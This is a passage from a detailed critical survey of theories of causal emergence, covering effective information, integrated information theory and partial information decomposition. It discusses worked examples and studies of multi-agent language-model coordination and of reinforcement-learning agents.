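Hoel can accept these conditions and still reply that they leave out what he wants to measure. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, he uses dynamical consistency only to decide which descriptions are valid, and then calculates what each valid description contributes. The abstract of the published version presents the theory as an answer to what macro scales add beyond compression. A consistency test cannot answer that, because a description can be perfectly consistent and still useless. For example, grouping all eight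 states together gives a model that correctly predicts only that the system will always be in one of those states. Dynamical independence has a similar limitation. In the toy firm from the last section, the employee's task is random each week. Nothing else about the firm helps predict the task, so it is dynamically independent, even though it has no effect on anything.

Liu and Zhang also separate the two questions. In their definition, a coarse-graining shows emergence if it is admissible, is more than a relabeling, and improves some chosen property. They note that the original theory did not include the closure defect in the quantity it maximized. In the eight-state system, the inconsistent grouping into A and B has 0.11 bits more EI than the best consistent grouping, but it introduces an error of 0.43 in a probability. Hoel's revised theory avoids this error by rejecting A and B. Jansma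 and Hoel's search, which skips the consistency test, would give A and B a CP of 0.81, compared with 0.42 for the consistent grouping into three.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, respond to Eberhardt and Lee by constraining the search for macro variables with high EI. Their neural network considers only variables from which it can predict the next micro data within a set margin of error. In one test, they took an epidemic model with two variables, the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and gave the network only two noisy copies of each. It recovered the original dynamics and predicted ten steps ahead better than the other networks they tried, even when the training data left out every case in which a third or less of the population was susceptible.

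The constraint is a practical safeguard, but it requires something different from consistency. Liu and Zhang distinguish between whether the macro rules correctly predict the next macrostate and whether a macrostate can stand in for the microstates it covers, and they think a usable description needs both. That seems too strict for Hoel's noisy eight-state system. Its macro description always predicts the next macrostate correctly, but it would fail because it cannot predict the noise.

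Hoel is right that validity and improvement are separate questions, but a higher score need not mean more causal power. Liu and Zhang apply their definition to an irregular polygon with 81 corners, averaging each run of nine corners to produce a polygon with 9. Its distance from perfect rotational symmetry falls from 1.65 to 0.83, and its distance from mirror symmetry also falls, so it shows "symmetry emergence". Yet nobody would conclude that the original polygon had a hidden symmetry. Liu and Zhang warn that, without independent reasons for choosing a property, their criterion may only show that a preferred description does better on a preferred measure. To avoid the same problem, Hoel needs a reason to think that EI or CP measures an amount of causation.

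### Better explanations and real patterns

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that higher EI at a macro level is no reason to credit that level with extra causal power. Because EI is calculated from interventions, it fits James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening on X would change Y. Dewhurst regards that account as a guide to causal explanation in science, but he doubts that it can show whether a macro level has new causal powers, which is what traditional emergentists want to know.

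Dewhurst adds that the problem would remain even if interventionism did describe causal powers. Because macrostates supervene on microstates, anyone who sets a macrostate must also set a microstate. Putting the eight-state system into B, for example, also puts it into state 8. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it changes several possible causes at once, so that it cannot show which of them produced the effect. He argues that if the macro level had gained causal power, we should expect a corresponding change at the micro level, which has undergone the same intervention, but only the description has changed.

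Dewhurst concludes that causal emergence is epistemic (about what we can explain and predict) rather than ontological (about something new in the world). He connects it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that a higher-level description tracks better than a lower-level one. He uses James Ladyman and Don Ross's definition, which requires a pattern to support predictions from some physically possible point of view. The pattern must also encode information about the system more efficiently than a complete list of micro details, and track some aspect of the system that would otherwise be missed. In the noisy eight-state system, a full record needs up to 3 bits for every time step, but the sentence "it stays among the first seven states" covers any number of steps.

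On this view, a macro description is more than a convenient fiction, because the system determines which description is more efficient, even though someone has to decide which features are worth tracking. Dewhurst thinks EI may be useful for finding the patterns that make such descriptions efficient. But he holds that someone who could track every microstate could, at least in principle, make the same predictions, so a pattern's usefulness is not evidence of a new causal power.

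In a comment on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel rejects the choice between strong and weak emergence. He holds that causal relationships really are stronger at macro scales, and that this is compatible with supervenience because macro scales turn information into a causally relevant form. Dewhurst can agree that the two are compatible and still say that "stronger" only means better suited to intervention and prediction.

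A better answer to Dewhurst is that there may be no further kind of causal power to find, a possibility he considers himself, citing the philosopher Holly Andersen. If interventionism captures all there is to causation, then a macro variable that makes a difference to what happens is a cause in the full sense. This fits scientific practice. Doctors say that smoking causes cancer without specifying a molecular arrangement, and the measures in *Consilience in Causation* apply to macro variables as readily as to micro ones. The complaint about fat-handed interventions is then much weaker. Nobody can change a room's temperature without affecting its molecules, so it makes no sense to demand an experiment that separates the two.

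The interventionist account is a strong defense of macro causes, but it doesn't show that they have more power than micro causes. It allows that the molecules and the temperature can both cause a thermostat's reading, and neither excludes the other. It also makes Eberhardt and Lee's objections more serious. If being a cause means making a difference under intervention, a variable whose effect depends on how someone sets it is a poor candidate for a cause, even if its EI is high.

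An agent's causal role also does not depend on causal emergence. A woman's wish to read causes her to get up if she would have stayed in her chair without the wish and would have got up whichever pattern of neurons had realized it. Both conditions could hold even if EI were higher for her neurons than for her wishes.

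## The view that an agent is a maximum of integrated information

Before we can say that a woman's wish caused her to get up, we must separate her from the furniture and the other people in the room. Effective information (EI) can't be used to make this separation, because it compares descriptions of a system that someone has already marked out. If a switch in Paris and a switch in Tokyo each reliably hold their position, each has an EI of 1 bit, and the pair has 2 bits. A thousand such switches have 1,000 bits and an effectiveness of 1, even if none of them has ever affected another. A set of switches can therefore score high on both measures without forming one thing.

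According to integrated information theory (IIT), Tononi's theory of consciousness, a set of elements counts as one thing only if cutting it anywhere would destroy some of the causal constraint the set places on itself. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) apply this test to agents in *A macro agent and its actions*. They argue that an agent needs a border set by its own causal structure, not by an observer's choice.

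### Cutting a system at its weakest point

The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a set of elements and treat everything else as background.
2. Work out how strongly the set's present state constrains its own previous and next states.
3. Cut some of the connections between its parts by replacing their signals with noise, and work out the constraint again.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut. The integrated information is the loss from the cut that matters least.

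*Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) gives the loss from a cut as p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of the next state that the present state most strongly favors, and q is that state's probability after the cut. A similar formula gives the loss for the previous state, and the smaller of the two values is used.

For example, suppose element A copies B's last state correctly 90% of the time, B copies A's correctly 60% of the time, and both are on.

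| Connections cut | Probability that both are on next | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | – |
| A to B | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| B to A | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.60 |

IIT compares cuts by their loss per connection. The weakest point is therefore the link from A to B, and the pair's integrated information is 0.14. The switches in Paris and Tokyo score 0 because no connection links them. A system also scores 0 if influence between two of its parts runs only one way, no matter how complicated the system is or how well it performs.

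The 2016 and 2020 studies described below use an earlier formula, so their values, written Φ, are not comparable with those in the table. Calculating Φ starts with a list of every element or group of elements that constrains the system in a way its parts do not separately. Φ is how much the least damaging cut changes the whole list.

### The exclusion rule

Many overlapping sets of elements can have some integrated information, such as a brain, half of that brain, and two people in conversation. In IIT, an exclusion rule determines which of these sets count as entities. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for sets of elements at every grain. The set and grain with the most integrated information count as one entity, and every other candidate that shares any of its elements is excluded. The search then repeats on the remaining elements.

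The rule is meant to avoid counting the same element's causal power twice. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used this argument in 2013 to show how macro causes can exclude micro causes, and IIT extends it from the choice of a system's grain to the choice of its borders.

*Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) uses a network to show how the two interact. The network contains the four noisy AND gates from the 2013 paper, arranged in two pairs. A gate always turns on if both gates in the other pair were on, and otherwise misfires 30% of the time. When all four gates are off, Φ is 0.11. Grouping each pair into one element, as the 2013 paper does, cuts the misfire rate to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and raises Φ to 0.60.

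The larger network adds two reliable gates, E and F, each of which slightly affects one of the original four. If we consider only single gates, the entity is the whole network of six, with a Φ of 0.17. But if we search across all grains, the entity is the two pairs, without E and F, and has a Φ of 0.60. So we can't settle the border before looking for the best grain, although EI requires that order.

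The comparison between grains still weights every state equally at each grain, which is what Aaronson objected to. Equal weights at the macro grain change the weights of the microstates, and Hoel and colleagues acknowledge that this reweighting allows the macro grain to score higher. A two-gate example from Marshall and colleagues shows how much it matters. The integrated information is 0.005 for the two gates and 0.79 when they count as one element. If we give that element's two states the weights that their microstates would have, 3/4 and 1/4, its value drops to 0.36. The weights therefore account for a little over half of the gain. Some of the rest arises because a single element has no parts to cut, so all of its constraint counts as integrated. The two gates score 0.14 before any cut, compared with 0.005 for their integrated information.

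### An agent made of logic gates

Albantakis and colleagues studied a simulated agent, or "animat", that plays a simple game. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat moves sideways to catch blocks that are 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those that are 4 or 5 wide. It succeeds 97.7% of the time. Its brain has two sensors, two motors, and three inner elements, A, B and C, that all affect one another. An evolutionary algorithm had produced this design in earlier work.

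They then replaced each motor and inner element with a black box of 10 to 17 logic gates. Each box takes four small time steps to do the work of the element it replaced. The brain now had 72 elements at the finest grain, but the animat behaved exactly as before. The table compares two descriptions of the animat's inner part in one state.

| | The 43 gates inside A, B and C | A, B and C as three elements |
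|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.032 | 0.213 |
| Elements and groups with their own constraint | 55 | 5 |
| Average strength of these constraints | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The weakest point is a connection between two gates inside B. At the gate grain, cutting it affects only those two gates. At the coarser grain, cutting it also weakens the influence of A and C on B. By this measure, the sensors and motors lie outside the border and belong to the animat's environment, because the sensors only send signals inwards and the motors only receive them.

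The team next asked what caused the animat to move left, which it does when motor 1 is on and motor 2 is off. They measured causal strength as the logarithm of the factor by which knowing the outcome raises the probability of an earlier state. Motor 1's output gate is an AND gate, so if it is on, both of its inputs were on. Knowing that it is on raises the probability of this earlier state from 1/4 to 1, a causal strength of 2 bits. Motor 2's output gate was off because one of its inputs was off, a cause with a strength of 0.42 bits. The two gates share no inputs, so at this grain each motor's state has a cause, but the combination that makes up the action does not.

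At the coarser grain, the combination has its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits. That cause is the state one large time step earlier, when sensor 1 and A were off and C was on. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the action "move left" has a causal explanation only at the coarser grain.

But the two analyses cover different lengths of time. One small step before the action, the signals are already inside separate motor boxes. One large step is four small ones, which is far enough back to include the elements that feed both motors. A gate-by-gate analysis that covered four small steps would include them too. IIT treats longer time steps as part of a coarser grain, so this does not contradict the theory, but the length of the step may explain the missing cause better than the grouping of gates does.

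The researchers also traced the chain of causes back through the whole trial, gate by gate. Causal strength peaked every four steps at the output gates of A, B and C, through which many signals pass. This is useful evidence that gate-level data can reveal a coarser grain. However, the researchers had designed each box with a single output, so some bottleneck was bound to appear.

They could not search every set and grain either, and they say that some smaller set of gates, or a grain between the two they compared, might have a higher Φ. The study shows that a macro description of an agent can have more integrated information than the agent's gates, but it doesn't establish that A, B and C are the entity that the exclusion rule would select.

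### Groups and their members

Under the exclusion rule, a group and its members cannot both be entities. The group is the entity if it has more integrated information than any of its members, and the members are the entities if each has more than the group. Marshall and colleagues use the rule to explain why individual brains are conscious and nations are not. Invented values for two people, Ann and Ben, show how the rule works.

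| Ann | Ben | Ann and Ben together | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Ann, Ben |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | Ann, Ben |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | The pair |

In the second row, the pair scores higher than Ben, but Ann scores highest and excludes every set that contains her. Ben is then the best remaining candidate. In the third row, Ann could still be one of the pair's units. IIT allows such a unit only two states, and its inner workings do not exist from the pair's point of view.

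Small changes can therefore have very large effects. If better communication raised the pair's value from 4.9 to 5.1, Ann and Ben would both stop being entities, even if each thought and acted almost exactly as before. A defender of IIT can accept this for consciousness, because it may seem odd for one experience to contain another, but it is much harder to accept for agency. A court can convict both a company and its director of the same fraud, and nobody thinks the company's guilt shows that the director decided nothing.

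Albantakis and colleagues allow for a milder view. They say that the gates and the three macro elements each have a causal border, and that the macro system is "more autonomous". In a footnote, they apply the strict rule to consciousness, which they distinguish from their own concern, autonomy. On the milder view, a firm and its employees could all be autonomous to some degree, much as causal power is spread over several scales in Hoel's revised theory. But we could then no longer use integrated information to determine which of them is the agent.

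### Dependence on the postulates

IIT starts with properties that its supporters think every experience has, and translates each into a requirement on physical systems. The exclusion rule comes from the claim that every experience is definite, with particular contents and no others. Someone who rejects that claim, or who wants a theory of agents rather than consciousness, has little reason to adopt the rule.

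Revisions to the theory's formula also change the results. Marshall and colleagues now require a macro element to be integrated in its own right, because otherwise we could build an entity out of parts that barely interact. The black boxes for A, B and C contain no loops, so they appear to fail this requirement, and the 2020 result would no longer hold.

Mayner and colleagues made a second change, setting integrated information to 0 for a system with only one possible next state, because they argue that such a system cannot make a difference to itself. A single element that usually holds its state now scores highest, at 0.43, when it does so 74% of the time, and scores 0 when it always does. EI, by contrast, is higher when the element is perfectly reliable. Under the revised formula, the two-gate example falls from 0.79 to about 0.004 at the macro grain, just below the 0.005 of the separate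 gates, so the micro grain has the higher value. If the gates misfire more than about 10% of the time, the macro grain is higher again. The animat's gates are deterministic, so its inner part would score 0.

The reply is that these revisions bring the mathematics closer to the postulates. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory of consciousness, but it gives little support to a theory of agency. A thermostat or chess program whose parts never fail doesn't seem less of an agent for that reason, and we have no independent list of agents to test each new formula against.

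### The cost of computation

The 43 gates of the animat's inner part have nearly nine trillion subsets, and each subset has many possible cuts. The number of grains grows even faster. In one of Marshall and colleagues' examples, four elements over two time steps form a single macro element. There are about 10⁷⁷ ways to assign the four elements' histories to the macro element's two states, and the researchers tested one that seemed promising.

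Shortcuts help with small systems. We can immediately rule out any set that lacks a path from every element to every other. In nearly all of their examples, Hoel and colleagues found that the series of groupings leading to the maximum included the best grouping at each level, which suggests that a step-by-step search might work. Marshall and colleagues say that for real brains the theory can at most guide the choice of candidates.

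Researchers can also calculate Φ for a few recorded signals. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (Leung and Tsuchiya, 2022) reports that normalized Φ peaked at about 5 milliseconds. IIT predicts that the peak should match the timescale of experience, which Marshall and colleagues suggest is around 30 milliseconds. In Leung and Tsuchiya's simulations, Φ peaked at the timescale on which the elements interacted, so the 5-millisecond peak may reflect only how quickly the recorded signals affect one another. This peak is weak evidence about the grain of a whole brain, and no comparable measurement exists for a group of people.

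### A reductionist reading

As with EI, a reductionist can accept every value of Φ and deny that integration adds any causes. *Integrated Information is not Causation* (Sánchez-Cañizares, 2023) develops this reply to an argument by Matteo Grasso and other supporters of IIT. Their example is a frog with one neuron that detects prey on the left and another that detects prey on the right. A large predator sets off both neurons, and the frog jumps over it. Two simpler frogs side by side, each with one of the neurons, would also escape. Grasso and his colleagues say that a reductionist, who considers neurons one at a time, cannot tell the single frog from the two. Under IIT the cases differ, because the neurons act together as a further cause only in the single frog.

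Sánchez-Cañizares replies that any sensible reductionist counts the interactions between neurons among the basic facts, and that these interactions differ between one frog and two. Φ can be calculated from the same basic facts, so it describes how the parts are organized without adding anything to what they do. He also objects that IIT equates integrated information with causal power without explaining how one gives rise to the other. He is not a reductionist himself, but thinks an Aristotelian account of form would be a better basis for resisting reductionism.

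Albantakis and colleagues answer that predicting an event is different from saying what caused it. They agree that the gates are enough to predict everything the animat does, but argue that only the macro description explains why it made that particular move. However, Sánchez-Cañizares's reductionist can also give a causal account, in terms of the gates and their connections.

The test for borders still largely works on the reductionist reading. Anyone can accept that feedback connects the parts of one frog but not two separate frogs, and Φ is one way to measure this difference in wiring. The reading gives less support to the exclusion rule, because if Φ only describes organization, a person and a group that includes that person can both be highly integrated without any double counting.

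## The view that a whole is emergent when it carries information its parts lack

On the reductionist reading, Φ only describes the organization of a system's parts. Another approach directly measures one aspect of that organization, the information about the future that the parts carry together but none carries alone. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) based a theory of causal emergence on this information in *Reconciling emergences*. Their theory requires no search for a best scale.

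Aaronson's objection does not apply to the theory, because Rosas and colleagues compare the whole with its parts one at a time, not with the complete micro description. They accept that a macro variable never carries more information than all the parts together.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to divide up the information that several sources give about a target. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, use eyesight as an example. Information about color is redundant, because we still have it when we close either eye. Information about depth is synergistic, because it comes from combining the two views. Information about anything that only one eye can see is unique.

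For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Parity is the standard example of synergy. The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Suppose two coin tosses set two bits, and the target is their parity. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity is equally likely to be even or odd. The first bit therefore gives no information about the target, and neither does the second. Together they determine it, so the one bit of information they give about it is entirely synergistic.

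| Sources and target | First source alone | Second source alone | Both together | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bits; target copies the first | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| Identical bits; target copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Independent bits; target is their parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In these three cases only one answer is possible, because none of the four quantities can be negative. Usually several answers are possible, because there are three equations and four unknowns. For an AND gate with two random inputs, each input alone gives 0.31 bits of information about the output, and both together give 0.81 bits. A common rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values. Redundancy is then 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.50 bits.

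Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through a different rule, which defines synergy as the most information someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input on its own. Here, that means revealing only whether the inputs match, which gives a synergy of 0.31 bits. They say that no rule is best for every purpose, because some of the properties people want from a rule are incompatible.

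### Emergence over time

To apply the decomposition to a changing system, we treat the present states of the parts as sources and the system's next state as the target. A feature V is any macro variable that depends only on the present state, such as a flock's center or a set of bits' parity. It is causally emergent if it gives information about the next state that no part gives on its own:

Un(Vₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) > 0

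Here Un means unique information and X stands for the parts. Stricter versions require that no group of up to k parts gives the information either.

In Rosas and colleagues' first example, the parity of a system's bits tends to persist, while everything else about the system's next state is random. If the parity persists nine times out of ten, the present parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next one, but no single bit gives any information about its own future or that of any other bit. Rosas and colleagues call this "causal decoupling" and compare such a feature to a "statistical ghost". The parity is also causally closed, since also knowing the individual bits doesn't improve the prediction. In the second example, the parity of all the bits determines the next value of the first bit, and coin tosses determine the others. Rosas and colleagues call this "downward causation" because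 a property of the whole affects one of its parts.

"Reconciling Emergences" proves that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts have some synergy about its next state. The amount of synergy is also an upper limit on the unique information of any feature. A researcher can therefore test whether a system is capable of emergence without first guessing which feature is emergent.

The theory shows only that a feature can be irreducible to any single part, though Rosas and colleagues present it as a way to reconcile supervenience with irreducible causal power. Parity is a simple function of all the bits, and anyone who knows them all can predict everything parity predicts. In the second example, a reductionist would say that the bits jointly determine the first bit, just as two inputs determine the output of a logic gate. Kim's exclusion argument concerned the complete physical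 state underlying a mental state, not single neurons, so the theory does not answer it.

### Three tests and what they can miss

The test of emergence capacity measures synergy without specifying a feature. Researchers usually apply it to pairs of parts, because a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more sources. For parts i and j, looking ℓ time steps ahead, the condition is

Syn(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ; (Xᵢ,ₜ₊ℓ, Xⱼ,ₜ₊ℓ)) > 0

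and the system's score is the median over all pairs. This misses synergy that involves three or more parts. If the parity of three bits persists, for example, every pair scores 0. The median is also 0 if fewer than half of the pairs have any synergy, and the values depend on the rule for redundancy.

The unique-information test applies the definition of emergence to a chosen feature, using the inequality given earlier. It is the most rigorous of the three tests, but it requires accurate statistics for combinations of all the parts' states. It can also miss emergence if the researcher chooses the wrong feature.

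The practical test needs much less data. Its score, Ψ, is the information that V gives about its own future minus the sum of what the parts give about that future:

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊ℓ)

If the parity of two bits always persists, Ψ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A positive Ψ means V is emergent, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it.

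Suppose, for example, that each of ten elements has a private bit and a copy of one shared bit. The shared bit and the parity of the private bits persist, and everything else is random. If V consists of the shared bit and the parity, it gives 2 bits about its own future. Each element gives 1 bit about V's future, through the shared bit, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, which does not reveal the synergy in the parity.

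Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back the redundancy that Ψ subtracts too often. Their first correction adds n − 1 times the redundancy common to all n parts, which here gives the correct answer, −8 + 9 × 1 = 1 bit. Further corrections account for information that only some of the parts share, but they require more computation.

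Rosas and colleagues encountered the same problem in a simulation of ten flocking birds, with the flock's center as V. Ψ was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. When they did not avoid one another at all, the center was very predictable, but Ψ was negative because the birds carried so much of the same information. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, the researchers set moving patterns called particles on a collision course and used V to record which types were present. Ψ was 0.58. This test for emergence is easy to pass because a particle covers several cells and could be in different places, so the state of any single cell gives little information about the particle's type.

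A positive Ψ also doesn't show that the parts interact. Suppose two coin tosses set the switches in Paris and Tokyo from the last section, and the switches then never move. Whether their positions match never changes, so knowing whether they match now gives 1 bit of information about whether they will match later. Neither switch alone gives any information about this. Ψ is therefore 1 bit, and "the switches match" counts as a causally emergent feature of two objects that have never affected each other. The pair also has 1 bit of emergence capacity under minimum mutual information, but integrated information theory gives it a score of 0.

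A defender can correctly reply that the match is a fact about the future that neither switch reveals on its own. But this makes synergy poor evidence that a set of things forms a collective.

### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used these tests to look for collective structure in groups of AI agents. In each round of the task, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

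The task is hard for agents that all behave alike. If the target is 127 and ten agents all guess 12, the total is 120. If they all guess 13, it is 130, and the group can alternate between the two totals forever. The group succeeds if three agents guess 12 and seven guess 13.

The main experiment used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in 600 groups of ten agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, the agents received characters and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adapt to complement them.

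Riedl used each agent's distance from an equal share of the target as the state of a part, and the group's total error as V. He sorted these values into two bins, high and low. Because small samples can produce synergy by chance, he compared each result with null models, which show what to expect without a given structure. One null model shuffles a game's rounds in blocks of two, keeping all the agents' guesses for a round together. Another swaps guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting differences between the agents. A third consists of simulated agents that mechanically guess the midpoint.

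The table gives p-values, except in the first row. A small p-value means a result this high would be unlikely under the null model.

| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Ψ, after removing time trends | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pairwise synergy with three bins, after removing time trends | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
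| Pairwise synergy with three bins, relative to midpoint-guessing agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Information from three agents about the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The evidence for synergy is statistically strong, but the effect is small. Across groups, the median Ψ was 0.07 above the shuffled games when Riedl removed time trends, and 0.11 above them when Riedl removed the midpoint-guessing pattern instead. About 3.5% of groups had a significant Ψ when tested individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the overall result comes from many small differences in the same direction.

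The third and fourth rows are a more serious problem because they support opposite conclusions about which groups have synergy. Riedl favors the comparison with midpoint-guessing agents as the stricter test, and attributes the third condition's failure in the other comparison to sparse data. That may be right, but a finding that reverses when the null model changes is weak evidence about how the prompts affect synergy.

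The result in the last row is much clearer. Only the instruction to think about others made the agents' present guesses informative about the group's next error. Three agents gave no more of this information than the best pair among them, so the gain came from pairwise alignment, not from any three-way structure. Agents given this instruction also differed from one another most consistently.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), with each increasing the benefit of the other by 27%. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop synergy. He takes the result to mean that a group needs both a common aim and complementary contributions. Identical copies of an agent could provide only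 the common aim. He estimates that the third condition, by increasing synergy, raised success by about 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents succeeded 60% of the time in the plain condition, 75% with personas, and 71% with personas and the instruction to think about others. For Qwen3, the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. Adding the instruction therefore did not reliably improve on personas alone. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned in circles about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

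The problem of the isolated switches applies here too. Ten agents that ignore one another can still produce a positive Ψ if each tends to repeat its own habits. If their deviations are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next, the group's total carries 1.20 bits of information about its own future and each agent carries 0.06 bits about that future total, so Ψ is about 0.59 bits. Shuffling blocks of rounds also breaks up these individual habits, so the group could still score above its shuffled games. Shifting each agent's record in time relative to the others would preserve the habits and remove the coordination. Riedl describes a null model of this kind, but his main results for Ψ use the block shuffle.

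The theory also assumes that a system's present state contains everything relevant to its next one. But the agents read the whole history of the game before each guess, so their latest guesses are not their complete state. The experiment is good evidence that prompts can change how agents' guesses relate to one another, but much weaker evidence that the groups formed collectives. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, and he acknowledges that he tested only one task and did not try to show that a group outperforms a single agent.

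### Emergence scores in agents that learn

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, looked for emergence inside a single artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. They trained neural networks on six simulated tasks, using two learning algorithms per task and networks with and without memory. Each combination had ten runs of a million steps. They tested the networks at 21 points in each run, for a total of 50,400 test episodes.

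The parts were 64 units in each network's hidden layer. Since a full decomposition was impractical, the researchers split the units into two groups at approximately the weakest link and averaged the activity within each group. Their emergence score adds the information the two averages jointly give about each average's future to the information they jointly give about the future of the whole. The score therefore misses any synergy that the averaging removes.

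To see whether the score changed in step with reward, they summarized its path with features such as its trend and number of peaks. They then found the direction of change that went with higher reward and compared it with the direction of the overall change. An alignment of 1 means the two directions were the same, and −1 means they were opposite.

| Task | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| Keeping a pendulum upright | 0.99 |
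| Landing a spacecraft | 1.00 |
| Walking on two legs in 2D | 0.86 |
| Walking on two legs in 3D | 0.35 |
| Walking on four legs in 3D | 0.49 |
| Surviving in Crafter, a 2D game like Minecraft | −0.95 |

Over single steps, alignment was close to 0 in every task. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that the negative value for Crafter may reflect more exploration early on. The overall alignments of standard measures of the networks' activity, such as entropy, did not differ significantly from those of emergence, so this result does not show that emergence has a special connection with reward.

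The prediction results are more promising. In all six tasks, emergence scores from the first fifth of training predicted final reward better than any single standard measure. The standard measures combined predicted it better than emergence alone in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to them improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the others. This is reasonable evidence that the score contains some useful information the standard measures lack. It doesn't show that emergence helps an agent learn, and Pigozzi and Levin say they have not established causation.

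### Prediction and causation

Comolatti and Hoel replied to Aaronson that mutual information under the observed distribution is not a causal measure. The same objection applies to these studies, which calculate mutual information from records of how systems behaved without intervention. Their results may therefore concern prediction rather than causation.

Suppose a hidden device controls two lamps and is permanently set either to make them match or to make them differ. Every minute it chooses one of the two permitted patterns at random. A record of many such pairs of lamps would look exactly like a record of two bits whose parity persists, so Ψ would be 1 bit. But switching one of the lamps by hand would not affect the next pattern, because the lamps have no influence on the device.

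Rosas and colleagues reply that their formulas need only the joint probabilities of present and future states. The results are about causes if those probabilities come from interventions, and about predictive ability, which economists call Granger causality, if they come from observation. Mediano and colleagues add that the two approaches agree when researchers have measured all the relevant variables. Rosas and colleagues also criticize Hoel's uniform interventions for counting transitions that a system may never make.

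The reply is right about the mathematics, but the word "causal" is misleading when applied to observed data. Someone who recorded the lamps without knowing about the device could not tell that the emergence was only predictive. Riedl's experiment assigned prompts at random, so differences between conditions are effects of the prompts. But the experiment did not intervene on the agents' guesses, so the synergy scores are only predictive.

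Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, respond to the problem by decomposing effective information (EI) instead. They set every part independently and uniformly at random, and define a part's unique contribution as its own EI about the target. Synergy is whatever remains:

synergy = EI(all parts → target) − Σ EI(each part → target)

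They prove that this can never be negative, and that redundancy disappears because the interventions remove any correlation between the parts. Dividing a part into smaller parts adds their synergy to the total, so the huge number of terms in a full decomposition isn't needed. The formula gives the following results, in bits, for the next state of the whole system.

| System | EI of the whole | Sum of the parts' EI | Synergy | Gain in EI from grouping |
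|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated switches | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Two bits whose parity persists | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Hoel's network of six AND gates | 2.43 | 1.87 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

This is a clear improvement on Ψ. The isolated switches now have no synergy, and neither would the lamps, because setting them by hand has no effect on what they do next. The second row also shows that a system can have plenty of synergy without any of Hoel's original kind of causal emergence. The equal values for the AND gates are an arithmetic coincidence.

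The new measure still involves debatable choices. It gives a single AND gate 0.19 bits of synergy, compared with 0.50 and 0.31 under the two earlier rules. The gate has no redundancy only if redundancy must come from correlation between the sources. Minimum mutual information gives it 0.31 bits of redundancy even though its inputs are independent. The result also depends on the intervention distribution. If each input is on 71% of the time instead of half, the output is on half the time and the synergy rises from 0.19 to 0.23 bits.

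For most real systems, nobody can set every part at random. Yang and colleagues therefore train a model to predict air pollution at different monitoring stations and intervene on the model instead. They say they mainly aim to interpret such models, not to infer causes directly from observations. The results apply to the atmosphere only if the model is accurate for combinations of pollution levels that may be absent from its training data.

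### Choosing the parts

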